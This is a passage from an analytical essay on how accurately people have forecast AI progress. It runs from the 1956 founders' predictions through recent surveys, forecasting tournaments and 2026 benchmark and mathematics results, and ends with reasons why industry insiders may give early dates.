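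HLMI doesn't clearly belong in any one of these rows. It is a computing technology, which makes it easier to forecast, but it includes physical work, which has been harder to forecast. And the successful computing forecasts were mostly about machines doing more of what they already did, at lower cost. For a date more than ten years away, the 14% figure seems closest to what people want to know, because it is the only long-range result in the table that required forecasters to get the timing right.

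### What the hit rates leave out

Muehlhauser knew all three studies when he reviewed the subject in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He hoped to learn how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts.

Old forecasts are often hard to check because their wording is vague. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to judge, because the forecasters never said how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another forecast from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access". The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. The verdict on such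 forecasts depends partly on how the judge interprets them.

Old forecasts also seldom include the probabilities needed to test their calibration. Kahn and Wiener are unusual because they left enough clues for Muehlhauser to guess what probabilities they had in mind.

His most serious objection, to my mind the one that does most damage to the table above, is that

 nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can be right most of the time by predicting that the world's population will grow. To measure skill, a researcher needs a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken when the forecasters were writing, or a straight continuation of the existing trend. No such poll exists for Kahn and Wiener's list. Their 80% on computers and communication may reflect insight, or it may be what any well-read engineer would have managed in 1967.

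New Space Economy reports that six of the eight methods in the Tauri Group's study beat a theoretical random guess. Muehlhauser does not find that comparison convincing, since it is hard to say what a random guess about an open-ended future would be. Tetlock avoided this problem in his study of political experts by giving every question a fixed set of answers, so he knew how well random guessing would do. But most of the forecasts he had been able to score by 2005 were for no more than five years ahead.

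It is also uncertain how hard the forecasters tried. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies usually had no plan to check their results, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved ever checked them. Forecasters who don't expect to be checked have little reason to spend much time on a forecast. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the team behind the defence study, aiming for at least 400 checked long-range forecasts, but found it difficult to learn from too.

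These objections weaken the cases for and against long-range forecasting equally. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made this point in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), a reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts because they think earlier futurists were embarrassingly wrong. At his request, the research firm Arb collected predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and scored them. Karnofsky judged the record fine overall, but three writers are a small sample for judging futurists in general.

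### The founders' dates

AI's own forecasting record starts badly. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of the field, was for ten people to work for two months. As Dr. Dobb's quotes it, the organisers expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts in which the same generation made longer-run predictions. The table gives the main forecasts he found, and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec for which *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the date.

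| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | a computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | a "really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | machines take over the hardest scientific problems | 1978 |
| John McCarthy | 1963 | a fully intelligent machine | 1973 |
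| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | the problem of AI "substantially solved" | within a generation |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | a machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984–2004 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | human-level machines, from trends in computing power | 2010 |

None of the predicted machines had been built by the forecast date. The chess forecast came closest, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, thirty years late.

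Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, is the most instructive case, because he kept revising his forecast and usually gave a range. In 1959 he guessed that the machine would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. That guess assumed the machine would come within a century, which he thought more likely than not but not certain, so his overall 50% date must have been later than 1979. By 1970 his central date was 1994, so the wait he expected had grown from 20 years to 24.

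Some of the most quoted predictions come from secondhand reports, which makes them weaker evidence. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about, greatly exaggerated its abilities, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". McCarthy's ten-year prediction comes from Moravec, who described the goal of McCarthy's Stanford project about 25 years later. McCarthy himself told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

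Muehlhauser also has doubts about Simon's sentence from 1960, which *Timeline of AI timelines* lists with a due date of 1985 instead of 1980. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This does not sound like HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. However, comparative advantage concerns who does which job most economically, so people can keep it even when machines are able to do every job. Simon did predict that machines would be able to do every job, and in 1980 they still could not.

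### Ninety-five predictions and a mislabelled column

A few famous failures are weak evidence about forecasters in general, so Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 published statements about the future of AI, dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. This required some guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart under such a rule, though the people who said them probably meant much the same thing.

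The two researchers found that the data did not support the joke that forecasters always expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. AI was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the others.

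Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI experts predict no differently from amateurs or from people already known to be wrong. Many others repeated this, and it became a standard reason for ignoring the dates experts give, although one of the two comparisons rested on a mistake.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, and 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" there. That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore went into the non-expert group.

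Good, Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and two others each had predictions both inside and outside the expert group. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert, but the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding between him and his co-author about what the data meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published the data.

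Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the forecasters did for a living. Grace gives his figures:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups made different predictions, contrary to the claim that experts sound just like amateurs. People who set out to build general intelligence were the most likely to expect it within a generation, perhaps because optimists are drawn to that work. Half of those outside the field expected to wait more than 75 years. These figures don't show whether the researchers were more accurate.

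The cluster is weaker among ordinary AI researchers, but it is still there. 27% of their predictions fall in that fifteen-year band. Another 23% lie beyond 75 years, which leaves 50% for the remaining sixty years, or about 12.5% for every fifteen. The band therefore has roughly twice as many predictions as an average fifteen-year period in those sixty years. Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, and a few predictions either way would change the result.

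Old and new predictions also remained similar after AI Impacts cleaned the collection. It removed duplicates, whole surveys entered as single predictions, and statements that were not about general AI, and it added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. Predictions from before and after 2000 were spread over similar distances into the future, except that all six made before 1980 were shorter than the median of 30 years.

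In his first write-up, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong went too far in arguing that modern experts with good information would be extraordinarily unlikely to give the same spread of dates as their mistaken predecessors. If AI has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, the chance of it not arriving within twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. "Twenty years" would then be the correct median in both 1960 and 2012. The chance of fifty-two years without AI would be 0.966⁵², or about 17%, so its absence by 2012 would not be very surprising.

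Real forecasters should not behave quite like this, because they should learn over time. Decades of disappointment should make their predicted dates later and visible progress should make them earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the two effects always cancelled out. AI Impacts treats the similarity as weak evidence that newer predictions reflect little newer information, which seems about right.

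The claim that human-level AI is "always twenty years away" is weaker still because the collection has so few independent sources. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Only three predictions were made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, so the collection doesn't show the steady stream of predictions over six decades that the phrase suggests.

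### How many researchers shared the optimism

People who expect a revolution soon are more likely to write about it than people who do not. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later, although in about half the comparisons there was little difference. The same bias probably affects the early years, when, according to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of AI publications did not discuss how fast the field would move.

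Some prominent people were openly doubtful, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop. In 1961 he said that efficient pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed, and in 1963 he called the prospect of machines taking over "a long way in the future". He expected no spectacular results within a decade or two from simulated networks of neurons, the approach from which today's AI systems descend, but thought it had a long-range future.

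At the 1961 discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, that his sceptical picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce, who had begun by saying he was no expert on computers, replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, which had a tiny fraction of a modern phone's speed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a longer critique. Muehlhauser expected to dislike it but found it largely correct.

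Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed back then. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky if he had read for less than 15 hours and talked mostly with them. If he had read for more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he made this guess knowing how the forecasts turned out, so it should not count for much. The founders' failure to persuade well-informed people at the time is firmer evidence.

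He says the optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts predicted human-level AI within the next couple of decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of that boom, to warn that expectations were too high.

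The best evidence on ordinary researchers is a poll from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported it, and the respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article describes hardly anything of the method, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The question was when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Armstrong, writing on Sotala's behalf in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), gives the counts for the 63 who answered:

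| Time until adult human level | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Only 17 of the 63 respondents to Michie's survey, or 27%, expected human-level machine intelligence within twenty years. The survey has about ten times as many respondents as the AI Impacts collection has public predictions from before 1980, and it gives a very different impression of the period. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had still not proved wrong.

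The median answer from the computer scientists polled in 1972 was 50 years, or 2022, since the 32nd of the 63 answers falls in the "50 years" row. By the standard of HLMI, that date was too early, and nobody yet knows by how much. By the looser standard of the researchers who told Cybernews in October 2026 that AGI already exists, it was off by only a few years. That accuracy may owe a good deal to luck, because the options were so coarse that someone with 35 or 60 years in mind might have ticked the same box. Still, the median was a far better guide than Simon's forecast, and the poll's respondents had no more feedback on such questions than he did.

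## Recent forecasts of AI progress checked against events

The predictions computer scientists made in a 1972 poll took decades to test. Since 2016, researchers have also collected forecasts about particular tasks and test scores only a few years ahead. Enough of these can now be checked to show how well AI experts, superforecasters and the public predict short-term progress. Most of them underestimated it, though by how much varied greatly with the question and who answered.

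### Two rounds of milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first AI Impacts survey, acknowledged that scientific breakthroughs are hard to predict. But it noted that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been regular over long periods, and that experts might be able to use similar regularities to forecast AI. The paper also gave readers a way to check the experts' forecasts, since respondents had dated 32 narrower milestones besides HLMI and expected AI to reach many of them within ten years.

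In June 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 352 respondents' median forecasts with what had happened. By his grading, which he admitted was subjective, six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six later, including those still overdue. The respondents had picked the right year for AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker (2019) and to write a high-school history essay (2023). They were badly wrong only about the mobile game Angry Birds. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten its best human players by the time he wrote, but it had not.

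The even split between early and late milestones in Alexander's table depends on when he checked, so it doesn't show that the forecasts were well calibrated. All six early milestones were forecast for 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. When he checked in mid-2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could be early or still pending, but not late. The late ones, such as folding laundry and handling phone banking, were forecast for 2022 or sooner. So the respondents were too optimistic about several tasks they expected within six years and too cautious about several they expected in ten.

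The 2022 respondents, who answered the same questions, did much worse. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all earlier than forecast. Any milestone reached by then had to be early, because the earliest forecast was for 2024. The stronger evidence against the forecasts is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If the group were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 should ever arrive that early.

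AI had reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey went out. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast in the survey was that AI would do this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and that they must have misunderstood the question. This would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had put four to ten years away. They also did poorly at guessing the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks AI mastered was only 0.1 to 0.2.

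Alexander suspects that many respondents convert their impression of a task's difficulty into a fixed number of years. Someone who always takes "hard, but people are making progress" to mean six years will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the earlier answer will look very good, although the same habit produced both. The data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone forecast moved three years later, half the shift that the habit alone would produce. The 2016 respondents' good score may therefore be partly due to luck.

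### Practised forecasters against experts

Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, from the company Hypermind, were furthest off. They did worse despite having more practice than AI researchers, who seldom make forecasts that anyone scores. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

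AI seems harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the pooled forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that made other participants more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

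The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school pupils.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
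|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' four errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that in the months before ChatGPT was likely to be wrong about all four. Multiplying the group's probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, but this treats the outcomes as independent and so makes the forecasts look worse than they were.

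Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

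The specialists in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI results alone don't show that specialists know things that generalists miss, because a general tendency to expect fast progress would produce the same results.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The typical public participant scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would be about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

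Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The rules therefore did well partly because of the mix of questions, and their success does not show that extending the trend would have predicted the jump in AI scores. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

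The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore did not help to identify whose long-range views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. This is not very strong evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes weak relationships hard to detect. But the tournament does not support the claim that better forecasters hold one particular view of the long-term danger.

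### A group that got most benchmarks right

The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the 421 responses. The median forecast was close to the actual result on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
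|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X and chosen to fill it in, so they were not a sample of AI researchers. Of the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Such readers follow new models closely, which probably helped. Their success shows that some people could forecast benchmarks a year ahead, but we cannot infer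 from it how the field as a whole would have done.

Some forecasters also had useful new information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was some 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasts made a few weeks earlier would have looked like another case of experts underestimating progress.

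Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, so they were very well calibrated, although only about four in ten respondents gave a usable range. For the revenue of AI companies, the ranges contained the answer only 58% of the time.

The respondents' largest error was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date; the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

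The forecasters overestimated public concern, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that effects outside the laboratory are harder to forecast partly because there are fewer good measurements to start from.

### The expert panel's first results

The LEAP panel began in the summer of 2025, and AI progress has already exceeded several of its members' short-range forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026) collected the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He is on the panel, and he reports his own forecasts for two of the benchmarks, both of which were higher than most.

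| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | passed in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
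| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel answered the question about software tasks again in spring 2026, when the longest task was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert now expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which METR added on 8 May, already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months.

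In October 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that OpenAI's revenue was well below the $70 billion that many outlets had given in September. The higher number counted sales through partners in full. This correction does not apply directly to Todd's total, which is for July, but it is a reason to check what that total included.

Quarterly sales are a better guide. OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic took in $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Their combined $27 billion is $108 billion at an annual rate, which is above the superforecasters' $90 billion three months before the forecast's deadline. However, Anthropic counts partners'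 sales in full, so the margin would be smaller if both companies used the stricter method.

Todd made two mistakes that others probably shared. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster rate continued. Second, he read benchmark scores too literally. An early rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores make AI look further from success than it is.

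He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. However, AI can beat a forecast for December 2026 at any time before then, but can't be shown to have fallen short until the deadline, so a list made in October will overrepresent forecasts that were too low. This bias cannot explain a benchmark score of 94% where even an optimistic panellist expected 32%, but it could affect the ranking of the groups.

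Forecasters can also overestimate the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February 2026 that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%. Yet Todd points out that even this scenario underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

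Professional forecasters have also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company and who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and might be the wrong tool. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled people on its forecasting test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI agent also came third in that spring's Metaculus Cup, behind two people.

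### The mathematics forecasts

The largest error concerns mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 8 September, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes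 problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours, with thousands of AI agents working in parallel.

Other forecasters had also been asked about such problems, in different words.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 50% by about 2050 |
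| AI researchers, December 2024 | the same | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 17 Metaculus users, question opened October 2024 | AI solves one independently, with the proof in a peer-reviewed journal | 50% by December 2035 |

The LEAP wording comes from a report by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the 60% from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the 20% from Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The last row comes from Metaculus's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

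The Riemann proof clearly meets the LEAP definition, which allows for human help. It does not meet the Metaculus one, since Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) similarly notes that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies for this autumn's results in general. A date of 2054 for the survey's milestone is hard to defend even if a strict reader discounts the proof because of this human help, since AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, according to Todd.

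A single early event does not prove that a forecast was bad, because unlikely events do happen. If a forecaster gives an event an even chance of happening within 29 years, and the same chance each year until it happens, she gives it a 4 to 5% chance of happening in the first two years. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation when the same researchers' forecasts for other intellectual tasks were also too late. In 2016, respondents did not expect AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal until 2066. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents in 2023 put this 22 years away.

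People who followed AI much more closely also did not expect it. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. The LEAP experts came closer than the researchers surveyed in December 2024, but they answered an easier question, and by then AI had already reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

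Todd's assumption resembles the distinction Armstrong and Sotala drew in 2012 between grind, which people can forecast, and insight, which they cannot. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Thousands of agents working for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes looks much like grind. If money and computing power can now produce some of the ideas that used to depend on a rare mathematician, this kind of progress may have become easier to forecast than it was in 2012.

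### What the misses imply for HLMI

If researchers predicted a mathematical breakthrough about 28 years too late, there is a fair case that their date of 2042 for HLMI is too late as well. Each task that AI masters early is one fewer that could delay HLMI. Some sceptics had also chosen this test in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to worry about AI was when it started solving Millennium problems. He has little patience with people who name a new test each time AI passes the old one.

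But the HLMI date depends on the last task AI masters, not the average one, so an early success changes the date only for forecasters who expected that task to be among the last. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to master office work in 2040, research mathematics in 2054 and home repair in 2060. Her HLMI date is 2060, and it stays there when AI masters research mathematics in 2026. If she had expected home repair in 2045, the early success in mathematics would have moved her HLMI date from 2054 to 2045.

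The surveyed researchers do not seem to have based their HLMI date on their date for the mathematical breakthrough. In December 2024 they put HLMI in 2042, twelve years before the breakthrough. That order is strange, though not quite contradictory, because a machine could outdo human workers at every task without solving a problem that no human had solved. If the two dates were independent, an error in one is weak evidence about the other.

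Long-range forecasts can also swing without much relation to particular achievements. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Metaculus users moved their forecast date for a general AI about 20 years earlier. They then added 15 years back, for no reason that Alexander could find, and moved the date sharply earlier again in April 2022, when Google published results that mostly confirmed an existing trend.

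The AI Digest survey is a more direct test because it asked the same people for benchmark scores and for an HLMI date. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher FrontierMath scores than those who expected it later. Across the benchmarks, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group very slightly ahead. Epoch AI notes that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and HLMI to take decades if they think the scores measure little of what HLMI requires. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, holds roughly this view.

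How much the proofs should shift a forecast depends on how closely success in mathematics correlates with success elsewhere. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to fast progress, with HLMI arriving by 2035, and 70% to slower progress. If she thinks the Riemann proof was three times as likely by 2026 under fast progress, Bayes' rule raises her 30% to 56%. If she thinks mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers, she might put the ratio at only 1.2, which would raise her 30% to 34%.

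The case for a large shift in the forecast dates is stronger for AGI than for HLMI, which also requires machines to do physical tasks such as folding laundry. It is also stronger for forecasts made before the recent results. The researchers who said 2042 answered in December 2024, when they had seen almost none of these results. Some later forecasters have already taken part of them into account, so correcting their dates for the errors in the 2022 forecasts would count the same surprises twice.

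Alexander warns that people on both sides make a related mistake. They accept that the forecasts are unreliable, then treat this as a reason to move the date in the direction they already favoured. The record since 2022 is a reason to move the date earlier, but it does not show by how many years. A more direct test will come in 2030, because one of the tournament's questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

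## Are people too optimistic about their own industry?

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the only group whose recent forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Insiders, people who work in the field they are forecasting, can give early dates for several reasons. Someone who has staked a career or a fortune on a technology seems likely to expect too much of it, but insiders can also give early dates because they know more than others do. How far to discount an insider's date depends on the reason behind it.

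### Four reasons for an early date

One reason is that enthusiasts choose the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view of AI as a mixture of knowledge and other factors, such as general optimism. Suppose a hundred equally well-informed people guess how long AGI will take, and their guesses are spread evenly between 10 and 60 years, with a median of 35. The 20 people with the shortest guesses then go to work on it. Their median guess is 15 years, and everyone else's is 40. If 35 years was the best available estimate, the insiders' median is 20 years too early and the outsiders' is 5 years too late, even though nobody reasoned badly or lied.

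This sorting of optimists into the field skews survey results because about 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. If sorting were the whole explanation for insiders' optimism, they would expect early dates from the day they entered the field, and experience would not make their dates any earlier.

Involvement could also change people's expectations after they join. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, contrasts the inside view, in which people imagine how their own project will unfold and tend to imagine it going well, with the outside view, in which they look up how similar projects turned out. New college students, for example, expected on average to do better than 84% of the others in their subject, which cannot be true of the average student. For transport projects, Flyvbjerg gives average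 cost overruns of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. If involvement is the cause, people should be more optimistic about their own projects than about a rival's.

Forecasters may gain money and status from bold dates, and Flyvbjerg thinks psychologists underrate such incentives. In *Delusions of Success* (2013), he objects to the word "optimism" for forecasts that people deliberately "cook" to get a project started. He and his colleagues tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for the errors in transport forecasts, and the political one fitted best. Showing forecasters the record of past projects may correct honest optimism, but people who exaggerate on purpose already know that record. If rewards are the cause, people will probably give earlier dates to investors than in private.

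The last reason is that staff at an AI company see new systems months before anyone else and know which experiments failed. If this information explains their early dates, their predictions should prove more accurate than other people's, and outsiders' predictions should move towards theirs as the information spreads.

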